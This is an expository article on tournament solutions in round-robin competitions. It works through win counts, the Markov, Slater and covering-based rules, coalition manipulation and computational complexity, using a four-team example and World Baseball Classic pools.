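# Tournament solutions and strategic manipulation in round-robin competitions

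## From a table of results to a winner

In a round-robin competition every team plays every other team once. A tournament solution is a rule that takes the finished table of results and returns the winner or winners. Often the choice is easy because one team has beaten all the others. It is harder when the results form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because any champion will have lost to another team. Mathematicians, economists and political scientists have proposed many rules for such cases. Computer scientists later studied how long each rule takes to compute and who can gain by manipulating the results. Sport is the most familiar use, but Suksompong's 2021 survey, *Tournaments in Computational Social Choice*, also lists voting, the ranking of web pages and interactions between biological species.

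A round-robin with n teams has n(n − 1)/2 matches, so four teams play six and five teams play ten. The results are usually drawn as a graph with a point for each team and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each match. Ding, Li and Wang (2026), in *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?*, define a tournament as this graph, so the word refers to the finished results, not the event. A team's win count is the number of arrows that leave its point, and its dominators are the teams that beat it.

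The graph cannot represent draws, and it does not record scores. Japan beat Chinese Taipei 13–0 and Australia 4–3 at the 2026 World Baseball Classic, but the graph shows both wins as identical arrows.

### Undefeated teams and cycles

A Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied elections, is a team that beats every other team. A table has at most one, since two teams cannot each have beaten the other, and it may have none. The official *2026 World Baseball Classic Standings* (2026) cover four pools of five teams. Japan, Italy and the Dominican Republic each won all four of their games. In the remaining pool, Canada and Puerto Rico both finished with three wins and a loss, so there was no Condorcet winner.

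Japan's pool also contained a cycle. According to Just Baseball's *WBC Pool C Recap* (2026), Australia beat Chinese Taipei 3–0, Chinese Taipei beat Korea 5–4, and Korea beat Australia 7–2. All three lost to Japan and beat Czechia, so they finished with two wins each and one quarter-final place left. Each had beaten one of the others and lost to one, so head-to-head results could not separate them. The organisers' next criterion was runs allowed per defensive out (an out is the dismissal of an opposing batter or runner) in the games among the tied teams. Each had allowed exactly seven runs in those games, so the order depended on how many outs each side had recorded, and Korea went through. The official match report, *Korea moves on to quarters with every run needed* (2026), notes that Australia would have advanced despite losing if Korea had won by fewer than five runs.

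In a more extreme case at the previous Classic, all five teams in one pool finished with two wins and two losses, so the win count did not separate any of them. *The wild 5-team tiebreaker, explained* (2023) reports that runs allowed per out decided the order, with Cuba first at 0.139, ahead of Italy at 0.157. In both pools the organisers had to use information that is not in the graph, which a tournament solution cannot do.

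If there is no Condorcet winner, so that every team has lost at least once, the results must contain a cycle. Starting from any team, we can move to a team that beat it, then to a team that beat that one, and so on. Every team has lost to someone, so we can always continue, and because the number of teams is finite, we must eventually return to a team we have already visited. The steps between the two visits form a cycle. The converse is false, since Japan's pool had a cycle lower down the table and an undefeated team at the top.

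If every possible table of results for n teams counts equally, the share with a Condorcet winner is n/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is half for four teams, 31% for five and about 2% for ten. Real teams differ in strength, so undefeated teams are more common in sport than this count suggests. Three of the four pools had one, which is well above 31%, though the sample is small.

### The four-team table

Reasonable rules can produce different winners even with only four teams. In the four-team table, A beats B and D, B beats C and D, C beats A, and D beats C.

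| Team | Beats | Dominators | Win count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, D | C | 2 |
| B | C, D | A | 2 |
| C | A | B, D | 1 |
| D | C | A, B | 1 |

There is no Condorcet winner, because one would need three wins and no team has more than two. Every team therefore has at least one dominator, so the walk described above must find a cycle. Starting from B, it goes to A, which beat B, then to C, which beat A, and can then return to B. This gives the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The results also contain a second cycle of three (A beats D, D beats C, C beats A) and a cycle of all four teams (A beats B, B beats D, D beats C, C beats A).

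A and B lead with two wins each, and both have a case for the title. A won the match between them, and the head-to-head result is the first tie-break criterion in the World Baseball Classic. But B lost only to A, while A lost to C, which every other team beat. C has a weaker case as the only team that beat A. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein use the same table, with different letters, to compare the common rules in *Tournament Solutions*. Depending on the rule, the winners are A alone, A and B, A, B and C, or all four teams.

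The same graph describes an election if each point is a candidate and an arrow runs from one candidate to another whenever a majority of voters prefers the first. Many of the rules come from the study of voting, and David McGarvey proved in 1953 that every possible table matches the majority preferences of some electorate.

### Sets of winners and lotteries

Rules come in two kinds, which differ in what they return. A tournament solution returns a set of teams. The set must contain at least one team and must not depend on the teams' names, so renaming the teams in a table must rename the chosen teams in the same way. In a three-team cycle, renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the table unchanged, so a tournament solution that chooses one of the three must choose all of them. Therefore, no tournament solution can pick a single winner from every table.

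A randomised tournament rule instead returns a lottery, which gives each team a probability of being declared the winner, with the probabilities adding up to one. Ding and colleagues write rᵢ(T) for the probability that the rule r gives to team i when the table is T. A rule that always names a definite champion is the special case in which, for every table, some team gets probability one. The definition does not require equal treatment of the teams. Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016), in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, note that a rule that always crowns player 1 satisfies it, which is one reason to impose further conditions.

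Any set can become a lottery if the organisers draw lots among its members. On the four-team table, the teams with the most wins form the set {A, B}, and an even draw gives each a probability of one half. A set shows which teams have a defensible claim without breaking the tie between them. Most work on match-fixing uses lotteries because their probabilities make it possible to measure how much a team gains when somebody changes a result.

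### Two basic requirements

A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one. A set-valued rule must return only that team, and a lottery must give it probability one. Choosing the team with the most wins is Condorcet-consistent, because a Condorcet winner has n − 1 wins and every other team has fewer. Drawing lots among all the entrants is not, since in Pool C it would have given Japan, which won all four of its matches, a one-in-five chance of first place.

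Researchers disagree about whether the condition belongs in the definition of a tournament solution, and Brandt and colleagues leave it out. Schneider and colleagues consider it essential for sport. They argue that spectators have watched the matches, and that a competition could hardly succeed if a team won them all but not the title. They consider the condition less important in settings such as elections, where nobody may ever learn how each pair of candidates compares. Their argument seems right for a league table, and nearly all the later work on match-fixing accepts it. However, the condition places no restriction on tables without an undefeated team, so a Condorcet-consistent rule may produce any result on the four-team table.

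A rule is monotone if a team can never gain by turning a win into a loss. For a lottery, if i beats j in table T, and T′ is the same table with that one result reversed, monotonicity requires rᵢ(T) ≥ rᵢ(T′), where rᵢ is i's chance of the title. For example, under the rule that draws lots among the teams with the most wins, if B deliberately loses to D, B drops to one win, D rises to two, and B's chance of the title falls from one half to zero.

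A Condorcet-consistent rule can still fail here. One such rule crowns the undefeated team if there is one and otherwise draws lots among the teams with the *fewest* wins. On the four-team table, it chooses between C and D. If B now loses to C on purpose, B and D have one win each, A and C have two, and B's chance rises from zero to one half. Nobody would adopt that rule, but real competitions have created the same incentive in less obvious ways. At the 2012 Olympics, the organisers disqualified four badminton pairs for trying to lose group matches in order to get easier opponents in the next round.

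For set-valued rules, the usual definition of monotonicity is that a chosen team stays chosen if one of its losses becomes a win. Brandt and colleagues describe this as one of the weakest conceivable versions. It doesn't limit which other teams join the set, so a team could win an extra match and still be chosen, but be tied with more teams than before.

### Who can change what

The simplest manipulator is a single team, which controls only its own effort and so can throw a match it would have won but can't win one it would have lost. In the four-team table, A could throw its match against B or D, and D could throw only its match against C. Monotonicity removes the motive for throwing one match or several, because each additional loss leaves the team no better off.

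A coalition, a set of teams that may fix only the matches among themselves, has more power. With k teams, it controls k(k − 1)/2 results and tries to raise the chance that one of its members wins the tournament. Suppose a random draw decides among the teams tied for the most wins, and C agrees to lose to A. A then has three wins and is a Condorcet winner, so the chance that A or C wins the tournament rises from one half to one. C gives up nothing, because it had no chance of winning. Monotonicity does not prevent this, because it concerns only the chance of the team that loses the match. Schneider and colleagues do not specify the motive, so the two might be teammates, or one might have paid the other. They exclude match-fixing for gambling profits because they hold that no tournament design can prevent it.

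The organiser chooses who meets whom but does not change any results. This choice has no effect in a full round-robin, where everyone meets everyone. It matters in a knockout, where the loser of each match is eliminated and most pairs never play. The graph then represents a forecast of who would win each match if it took place, rather than actual results. With the four-team table as the forecast, an organiser who favours B should pair A with C and B with D in the semi-finals. C eliminates A, B eliminates D, and B beats C in the final. Either of the other two draws makes A the champion. Suksompong also describes versions of the problem in which the organiser may bribe a limited number of players to lose.

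### How hard a problem is to compute

Some of these rules and manipulations are harder to compute than others, and computer scientists grade the difficulty by how fast the work grows with the size of the table. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* treats this as the standard mark of a problem that can be solved in practice. Counting wins takes polynomial time because it means reading each result once. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed answers can be checked in polynomial time. Checking an answer can take far less work than finding one. For example, playing out one draw of a 16-team knockout takes 15 matches, but there are 638,512,875 different draws to search. Nobody has a polynomial-time method for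 any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, though this is unproved. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and researchers suspect that they are harder still. All three grades describe the worst case, so a particular table may be much easier to solve than the grade suggests.

A problem can be NP-hard without provably needing exponential time. An OpenAI model supplied an example in October 2026 when it refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about logical formulas, requires exponential time. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm does not carry over to NP problems in general. It also has no practical effect for now, because Szeider (2026) calculated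 in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

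## Counting wins and overturning the fewest results

The most familiar way to choose a winner from a full table is to count wins. The Copeland rule returns every team with the highest win count, so on the four-team table it returns A and B, which have two wins each. The mathematician Arthur Copeland proposed the rule for elections in 1951, long after sports leagues had begun ranking teams in much the same way.

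Ernst Zermelo reached the same ranking in 1929 while trying to estimate each player's strength. In his model, a player of strength s beats one of strength t with probability s/(s + t). This is now called the Bradley–Terry model, and Newman (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons*, notes that statisticians still commonly fit it with an algorithm Zermelo introduced. The best-fitting strengths make each player's expected number of wins equal the actual number. For the four-team table, they are 3 for A and B and 1 for C and D. A's expected number of wins is then 1/2 against B and 3/4 against each of C and D, which adds up to its actual total of 2. In a full round-robin, every player faces all the others, so a stronger player always has a higher expected total, and the strengths must rank the players as the win counts do.

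*Rankings from Round-Robin Tournaments* uses a broader version of this argument against Stephen Goddard, who had objected to win counts in 1983. It describes a general class of models of competition that all lead to ranking by number of victories. This defence depends on the assumption that a single number captures a team's strength. If C's style of play troubles only A, no set of strengths can represent that.

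### Rubinstein's axioms

In 1980 the economist Ariel Rubinstein defended win counts without assuming anything about strength. He listed three conditions, or axioms, and proved that only one way of ranking the teams satisfies all of them. The result concerns complete rankings, with ties allowed, and not just the choice of a winner. Abdelmeged, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Theory of Side-Choosing Games to Create and Disseminate Knowledge*, spell the axioms out:

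- Anonymity: the ranking does not depend on the teams' names.
- Positive responsiveness: a team that turns a loss into a win moves above every team that was level with it.
- Independence of irrelevant matches: the order of two teams does not depend on matches in which neither of them played.

The four-team table shows how these conditions force the result. Suppose C had beaten D. Then D would have lost to everyone, and A, B and C would form a cycle, so anonymity puts those three level. The real table differs only in the match between C and D, which involves neither A nor B, so independence keeps A and B level.

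If B had beaten A, B would have beaten everyone, and A, D and C would be level below it because they would form a cycle. The match between A and B does not involve C or D, so C and D are level in the real table too. Changing A's loss to B back into a win lifts A above C and D, by positive responsiveness. That leaves A and B level at the top and C and D level below them, which is the ranking by wins.

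Independence is a weaker form of Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition from voting theory. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) explains that under Arrow's condition, only the comparison between A and B can decide their order. This is too strong for tables of results. In a three-team cycle, anonymity puts A level with B even though A beat B, so under Arrow's condition a head-to-head win could never put any team above another. Rubinstein's version also counts how the two teams did against everyone else.

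*Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 2006) lists a later characterisation by Dominique Henriet that replaces Rubinstein's independence axiom with independence of cycles. Reversing every result in a cycle leaves the win counts unchanged, because each team in the cycle loses one win and gains another.

Anonymity and positive responsiveness are hard to dispute, but independence is questionable. D's win over C is evidence that C is weak, which makes A's loss to C look worse and B's win over C less impressive. It also makes D look stronger, and both A and B beat D. The Copeland rule uses none of this information. A gets the same credit for beating B and D, who have three wins between them, as B gets for beating C and D, who have two.

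### Tie-breaks from the strength of opponents

Chess organisers rank players by total points and use their opponents' scores only to break ties. The usual tiebreak in a round-robin is the Sonneborn–Berger score. FIDE, the international chess federation, defines it as the sum, over all rounds, of the opponent's final score multiplied by the points taken from that opponent. A player therefore gets the full score of each opponent beaten and half the score of each opponent held to a draw. On the four-team table, A gets 2 + 1 = 3 for beating B and D, and B gets 1 + 1 = 2 for beating C and D, so A wins the title. Hermann Neustadtl proposed the score in 1882. William Sonneborn and Johann Berger, after whom it is named, advocated a variant that adds the square of the player's own score.

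The rules of the second-tier event at the 2026 Tata Steel Chess Tournament separate players tied for first by their own game, then by Sonneborn–Berger, then by the number of games played with the black pieces, and finally by lot. FIDE's handbook also includes the Koya system, which counts points against players who scored at least half the maximum. In the four-team table, only A and B meet that threshold, so the Koya system counts only their own match and again favours A.

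Another of FIDE's measures, the Buchholz score, adds up the scores of all a player's opponents, regardless of the player's results against them. It cannot break ties on points in a full round-robin. Everyone has played everyone, so a player's Buchholz score is the total of all players' points minus the player's own, and players with equal points have equal Buchholz scores.

Sonneborn–Berger violates Rubinstein's independence condition when it separates A from B. If C had beaten D, then A, B and C would each have two wins and a Sonneborn–Berger score of 2. A's advantage over B therefore depends on a match that neither of them played in.

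Sonneborn–Berger replaces each win with the beaten team's win count. We can repeat this step by replacing each win with the beaten team's Sonneborn–Berger score, and so on. Brandt and colleagues call the result the Kendall–Wei method and note that the process always converges. In the four-team table, A and B start with 2 each, then have 3 and 2 after one step and 3 each after two. The teams' shares of the total eventually settle at about 0.32 for A, 0.28 for B, 0.23 for C and 0.17 for D. These scores take full account of whom a team beat, but a loss doesn't directly lower a team's score.

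### The Markov rule

The Markov rule counts both wins and losses. In its model, one team holds a title, and at each step a challenger is drawn at random from the other n − 1 teams. If the challenger beat the holder in the table, it takes the title. Otherwise the holder keeps it. The rule picks the team or teams that hold the title for the largest share of the time in the long run. Brandt and colleagues attribute this picture to Jean-François Laslier, who compared it to table tennis in which the winner stays at the table and a random newcomer replaces the loser.

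A holder with w wins keeps the title with probability w/(n − 1), and each team that beat the holder takes it with probability 1/(n − 1). With four teams, A keeps the title with probability 2/3 and loses it to C with probability 1/3. When C holds the title, C keeps it with probability 1/3, and B and D each take it with probability 1/3.

In the long run each team must gain the title as often as it loses it. Writing a, b, c and d for the teams' shares of the time, and cancelling the common factor of 1/3, we get four equations:

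- A loses the title only to C and takes it from B and D, so a = b + d.
- B loses it only to A and takes it from C and D, so b = c + d.
- C loses it to B and D and takes it from A, so 2c = a.
- D loses it to A and B and takes it from C, so 2d = c.

Solving in terms of d gives c = 2d, a = 4d and b = 3d. The shares must add up to one, so they are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D, and the Markov rule picks A. C and D each won once, and D beat C, but C finishes above D because its win was over A. An undefeated team never loses the title once it has it, so its share is one. Solving equations like these takes polynomial time.

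Slutzki and Volij (2002), in *Scoring of Web Pages and Tournaments*, get scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the same table from a betting system. A bet on a team pays the beaten opponent's score each time the team wins and costs the team's own score each time it loses. The scores are set so that every bet breaks even. They also prove that each team's score is proportional to the number of trees rooted at that team in which every other team's parent is a team that beat it. Four such trees are rooted at A, because B's parent must be A, D's can be A or B, and C's can be B or D.

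The Markov rule is closely related to PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, but the two treat losses differently. If each loss is a link from the loser to the winner, a web-style score divides a team's whole score equally among the teams that beat it, however many there are. Slutzki and Volij's example then gives A and C 4 each, B 3 and D 2. C lost two of its three matches but ties with A because it receives A's whole score. They argue that this makes sense for web pages, since a page loses nothing by linking to others, but not for matches, where a loss should count against a team. Their objection seems right, and it is a good reason not to rank teams with an unmodified web algorithm.

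### The Slater rule

Patrick Slater's 1961 rule finds the rankings of all the teams that contradict the fewest results and returns the teams at the top of those rankings. A ranking contradicts a result if it places the loser above the winner. On the four-team table, the ranking A, B, D, C contradicts only C's win over A. Every ranking contradicts at least one result because the results contain three cycles. C's win over A is the only result that belongs to all three, so overturning any other single result would leave a cycle in place. A, B, D, C is therefore the only best ranking, and A is the only Slater winner.

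The Copeland rule fits the same description with a smaller demand. Brandt and colleagues point out that it picks the teams that would become undefeated after the fewest changes. The Slater rule also requires the other teams to fall into a consistent order, and that is what separates A from B:

| Team placed first | Its own losses to overturn | Further results to overturn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
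| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If B had beaten A, the other three would still form a cycle, and breaking it would mean overturning one more result. When some pairs have drawn or never met, the two rules can have no winners in common. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, in *The Computational Complexity of Choice Sets*, give an example with five alternatives in which each rule picks a different single winner.

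Writers on sports ranking call Slater's idea the minimum violations ranking, as in *On the Minimum Violations Ranking of a Tournament*. In graph theory it is the minimum feedback arc set problem, the problem of finding the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves a graph without cycles. In a tournament, reversing the arrows in such a set also removes every cycle, leaving the teams in a single order. On the four-team table, the set contains one arrow, from C to A.

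### How hard it is to find a Slater winner

The feedback arc set problem is NP-hard on tournaments. This was an open question for many years, until Alon, Conitzer, and Charbit and colleagues proved it independently in 2006 and 2007. Deciding whether a given team is a Slater winner is also NP-hard.

That second problem seems to be harder than the problems in NP, whose proposed answers can be checked in polynomial time. To show that A is a Slater winner, we could produce a ranking with A at the top that contradicts, say, 12 results, which anyone can check quickly. But we must also show that no ranking contradicts fewer, and nobody knows how to give a short proof of that for every table.

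Lampis (2021), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, found the exact level of difficulty. The problem is Θ₂ᵖ-complete, which means that it is among the hardest in a class called Θ₂ᵖ. This class contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could put a small number of questions to a device that instantly answers any question in NP. The number may grow only with the logarithm of the size of the input. (Allowing more questions, but requiring the computer to ask them all at once, gives the same class.)

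With ten teams and 45 matches, for example, either a ranking or its reverse contradicts at most 22 results, so the minimum is between 0 and 22. Repeatedly halving this range finds the minimum with at most five questions of the form "is there a ranking that contradicts at most k results?" A sixth question is whether some ranking with that minimum has A at the top. Olivier Hudry had shown that the problem belongs to Θ₂ᵖ and conjectured that it was complete for the class. Lampis proved the conjecture by turning logical formulas into tables of results, and showed that the problem is just as hard even when the tables come from the votes of only seven people.

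An ordinary league is still small enough to solve exactly. Twenty teams have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings, but a program can avoid trying them all by storing the best order for each subset of the teams, and there are only about a million subsets.

Good approximations exist for larger tables. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra, in *Ordering by Weighted Number of Wins Gives a Good Ranking*, prove that ranking by wins, with ties broken in any way, contradicts at most five times as many results as the best ranking does. On the four-team table it contradicts between one and three results, depending on how ties are broken. Other methods get as close to the minimum as we like in polynomial time, but they take longer the closer we want to get. These approximations help produce a reasonable order for the whole field, but are less useful for naming a champion, because a ranking only slightly worse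 than the best can have a different team at the top, as B's total of two shows.

### Copies of a weak team

The Slater rule can also change its winner when extra copies of a weak team enter. Suppose C's club enters more teams, each of which beats A and loses to B and D, as C did. A ranking with A at the top contradicts every C team's win over A, so each added copy adds one contradiction. A ranking that puts B first, then D, then the C teams, then A contradicts only A's wins over B and D, however many copies there are. With one C team, A wins because its ranking has one contradiction and B's has two. With two C teams, A and B are both Slater winners, and with three, B wins alone. Placing other teams between the C teams cannot reduce the number of contradictions further, because a lemma that Lampis takes from Conitzer shows that some best ranking always keeps the copies together.

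The other two rules switch even sooner. One extra copy of C gives B a third win while A stays on two, so B becomes the only Copeland winner. If the original C beats its copy, the Markov shares become 0.375 for B and 0.25 for A. Composition consistency would prevent this, but none of the three rules has that property. The objection is strongest in elections, where a party might put up several nearly identical candidates. In a league, the extra teams have beaten A on the field, and it is not obvious that those defeats should have no effect.

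## Removing outclassed teams

The Copeland, Markov and Slater rules are meant to identify the best team. A more cautious approach is to remove the teams that others have clearly outclassed and treat all the remaining teams as winners. The top cycle, the uncovered set, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set do this, in order of increasing strictness. All four select only the Condorcet winner when there is one, so they select Japan alone in its pool at the 2026 World Baseball Classic. In the 2023 pool that ended in a five-way tie, they keep all five teams.

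### The top cycle

A group of teams is dominant if every member beat every team outside the group. The top cycle is the smallest dominant group. It is unique because, of any two dominant groups, one contains the other. Otherwise each group would have a member that the other lacked, and those two teams would each have beaten the other.

To find the top cycle, we start with the teams that have the most wins and add every team that beat one of them. We then add every team that beat one of the teams just added, and repeat until there are no more to add. In the four-team table, we start with A and B, add C because it beat A, and add D because it beat C, so the top cycle is all four teams.

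The starting teams must belong to the top cycle. Its members have beaten every team outside it, so an outside team can only have beaten other outside teams and has fewer wins than any member. Each added team also belongs to the top cycle, because only a member can beat a member. When the process stops, no outside team has beaten anyone in the group, so the group is dominant. Brandt and colleagues note that this takes linear time, so the work grows in proportion to the number of results.

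The wins column of a league table is enough to find the top cycle by hand. The top k of n teams form a dominant group exactly when they have k(k − 1)/2 + k(n − k) wins in total, one for each match among themselves and one for each match against the rest. In the four-team table, the top one, two and three teams have 2, 4 and 5 wins in total but need 3, 5 and 6, so the top cycle contains all four teams.

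The top cycle often removes very few teams, and in an election it can keep a candidate even when every voter prefers the same other candidate. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A, B, D, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, D, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, D. Their majority preferences give the same results as the four-team table, so D is in the top cycle even though all three voters prefer B to D.

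### Covering and the uncovered set

One team covers another if it beats that team and every team that the other beats. B covers D because B beat both D and C, the only team that D beat. The uncovered set contains every team that no other team covers. Peter Fishburn proposed it in 1977 and Nicholas Miller in 1980.

This rule solves the problem with the three voters. If every voter prefers B to D, then any voter who ranks D above some third candidate also ranks B above that candidate. B therefore wins every majority comparison that D wins, and it also beats D, so it covers D. Brandt and colleagues report a converse, that a tournament solution avoids all candidates like D only if it always chooses from the uncovered set.

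A team is in the uncovered set exactly when it can reach every other team in at most two steps, either by beating that team or by beating a third team that beat it. To see why, suppose team j beat team i. By definition, j covers i unless i beat some team k that j did not beat. Since every match has a winner, k must have beaten j, so i reaches j in two steps through k. Therefore, no team covers i exactly when i can reach every team that beat it in two steps.

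In the four-team table, A beat B and D, and it reaches C through B. B beat C and D, and it reaches A through C. C beat A, and it reaches B and D through A. D beat C and reaches A through C, but it cannot reach B in two steps because only A beat B, and D lost to A. The uncovered set is therefore A, B and C.

The two-step description gives a short proof that a team is a winner. For A, the proof consists of three results: its wins over B and D, and B's win over C. According to *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025), n − 1 results are always enough to show that a team belongs to the uncovered set or the top cycle. In a league of 20 teams, that is 19 of the 190 results, whereas proving that a team has the most wins can take as many as 171.

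Matrix multiplication gives a fast way to compute the uncovered set. The results form a grid with a 1 wherever the row team beat the column team and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying this grid by itself as a matrix counts the two-step routes from each team to every other. A team is uncovered if, for every other team, its row has a non-zero entry in at least one of the two grids. D's row has an entry for C in the original grid and one for A in the product, but none for B in either, so D is covered. With n teams, checking every pair directly takes about n³ steps, and fast matrix multiplication needs fewer.

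A Copeland winner, meaning a team with the most wins, is always uncovered. If j covers i, then j beat i and every team that i beat, so j has at least one more win than i. Seedig (2014) notes in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions* that Slater and Markov winners are also always uncovered.

### The minimal covering set

A team can avoid being covered by beating an opponent that is out of contention. Suppose a fifth team, E, joins the four-team table, beats B and loses to A, C and D. A covers E, because A beat E and also beat B, the only team E beat. But B no longer covers D, because D beat E and B did not. The uncovered set is now A, B, C and D. If we remove E and apply the rule again, B covers D once more, and only A, B and C remain.

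We could keep applying the rule until nothing changes, which gives the iterated uncovered set. However, Brandt and colleagues warn that repeating a rule in this way often destroys monotonicity. In 1988 the economist Bhaskar Dutta proposed the minimal covering set, which removes at least as many teams and remains monotone. It is the smallest set of teams that meets two conditions:

- Internal stability: if only the teams in the set had played, none of them would cover another.
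- External stability: if any one outside team joined them, some member of the set would cover it.

With E in the competition, the set {A, B, C} meets both conditions. Its members form a cycle of three, so none covers another. If D is added to the set, B covers D, and if E is added, A covers E. Brandt's *Tournament Solutions and their Applications to Multiagent Decision-Making* uses this five-team table and lists its covering sets as {A, B, C}, {A, B, C, D} and all five teams. The smallest, {A, B, C}, is the minimal covering set, and it stays the same when E is removed.

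It is debatable whether D should be removed. B, C and D each have two wins, and D beat a team that B lost to, which leagues normally reward. The argument for removing D is that only its win over E keeps B from outclassing it, and E has no claim to the title. This argument seems more persuasive in an election, where E might be a candidate with no hope of winning, than in a league, where B had the same chance to beat E and failed.

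Dutta proved that every table has exactly one minimal covering set. The main step is to show that any two externally stable sets share at least one team. Brandt (2008) shows in *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* that the teams they share must then form an externally stable set. If there were two different smallest sets, their shared teams would form an even smaller one, which is impossible.

Brandt argues by contradiction. Let X and Y be externally stable, and let Z be the set of teams they share. Suppose some team i outside Z could join Z without any member of Z covering it. Let Q be the teams in Z that i beat. Q cannot be empty, because otherwise every member of Z would cover i. No team in Z beat all of Q, because such a team would be outside Q, so it would also have beaten i and would therefore cover i.

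Now let X′ be the members of X that beat all of Q, and Y′ the members of Y that did. X′ and Y′ have no team in common, since such a team would be in Z. Neither set is empty. The team i is outside at least one of X and Y, say X, so some member of X covers i and therefore beat all of Q. That member is outside Y, so some member of Y covers it and also beat all of Q. In the same way, each team in Y′ is covered by some team in X′, and each team in X′ by some team in Y′. If only the teams in X′ and Y′ had played, X′ and Y′ would be two externally stable sets with no team in common, which contradicts the main step.

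### The bipartisan set

The bipartisan set comes from a game between two players who have both seen the finished table. Each secretly names a team. If they name different teams, the player whose team won the match between the two teams gains a point and the other player loses one. If they name the same team, neither scores. The game is zero-sum, and when three teams form a cycle, it is rock–paper–scissors.

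If there is a Condorcet winner, both players should name it. Otherwise any fixed choice loses to an opponent who predicts it, so a player should choose at random. A lottery over the teams is optimal if no team can score more than zero against it on average. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an optimal lottery exists. The bipartisan set contains the teams that the optimal lottery picks with positive probability.

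For the four-team table, let a, b, c and d be the probabilities of naming each team. If the opponent names A, it scores against B and D and loses a point to C, so its average is b + d − c. An optimal lottery must keep this and the corresponding averages for the other teams at or below zero:

- A: b + d ≤ c
- B: c + d ≤ a
- C: a ≤ b + d
- D: c ≤ a + b

Together, the conditions for B, C and A give c + d ≤ a ≤ b + d ≤ c, so d is zero and a, b and c are equal. The optimal lottery therefore assigns probability one third to each of A, B and C, and the bipartisan set is {A, B, C}.

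Larger tables need a computer, but the method is the same. The conditions are linear inequalities, plus the requirements that no probability is negative and that the probabilities add up to one. Linear programming, a standard technique, solves such systems in polynomial time. Since a table has only one optimal lottery, any solution is the right one.

Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton proved this uniqueness in 1993, and David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan proved it independently in 1995. An argument about odd and even numbers shows it. If there were two optimal lotteries, choosing between them with a coin toss would give a third optimal lottery. A lottery averages zero against itself, and no team averages more than zero against an optimal one, so every team that the mixed lottery can select averages exactly zero against it. Those teams must also average zero against each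 of the two original lotteries. This means that, under both lotteries, the total probability of the teams that each team in this group beat equals the total probability of the teams that beat it.

We can subtract a multiple of one balanced lottery from the other to get balanced weights, possibly negative, in which some but not all teams have weight zero. Because the balance conditions involve only whole numbers, we can choose these weights to be whole numbers with no common factor. Let W be their total. For a team with weight w, the teams it beat and the teams that beat it have equal total weights, so W − w is even. The weights are therefore all even or all odd. Since one weight is zero, they are all even, which contradicts their having no common factor. Hence there cannot be two optimal lotteries.

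The same argument shows that the bipartisan set always has an odd number of teams. If we write the probabilities of the optimal lottery as whole-number weights with no common factor, the weights cannot all be even, so they are all odd, and so is their total. Odd weights have an odd total only if the number of teams is odd. Seedig gives an eight-team example in which the optimal lottery includes seven teams, with probabilities of 7, 7, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 out of 23.

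Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020), in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*, use Laslier's test for whether a team belongs to the bipartisan set. A team belongs if it would win more often than it lost against a team drawn from the optimal lottery for the other teams. In the four-team table, A is the Condorcet winner when C is removed, so the lottery always picks A. C beat A, so C belongs to the set. When D is removed, the lottery gives A, B and C a one-third chance each. D would win only one time in three, so it does not belong.

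The probabilities do not measure strength. C won only one match but has the same probability as A and B, because naming C is the only way to beat a player who always names A. Brandt and colleagues note that keeping only the teams with the highest probability would produce a rule that is not monotone. This limits how directly a league could use the lottery to choose a champion. C's win over A counts in its favor, but a one-in-three chance of the title would be hard to explain to B's supporters, whose team beat C and won twice as many matches.

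### How the four sets fit together

On every table, the bipartisan set lies inside the minimal covering set, which lies inside the uncovered set, which lies inside the top cycle.

The last of these inclusions, that every uncovered team is in the top cycle, is the simplest to prove. A team outside the top cycle can only have beaten other teams outside it. Every member of the top cycle beat that team and all the teams it beat, and so covers that team.

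The minimal covering set lies inside every externally stable set, because the teams it shares with any such set also form an externally stable set. It therefore lies inside the uncovered set, because the uncovered set is externally stable. If j covers i, j has more wins than i. If another team covers j, that team also covers i and has even more wins. This chain must end at an uncovered team that covers i, and that team still covers i when we ignore the other covered teams.

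Every externally stable set X contains the whole bipartisan set. The proof uses the optimal lottery for the members of X alone. For any team outside X, some member of X beat that team and every team in X that it beat. The outside team therefore does no better against the lottery than that member, whose expected score is at most zero. So the lottery is also optimal for the whole table, and since the table has only one optimal lottery, the bipartisan set lies inside X. This also gives a short proof of Dutta's theorem that any two externally stable sets share a team, since both contain the bipartisan set.

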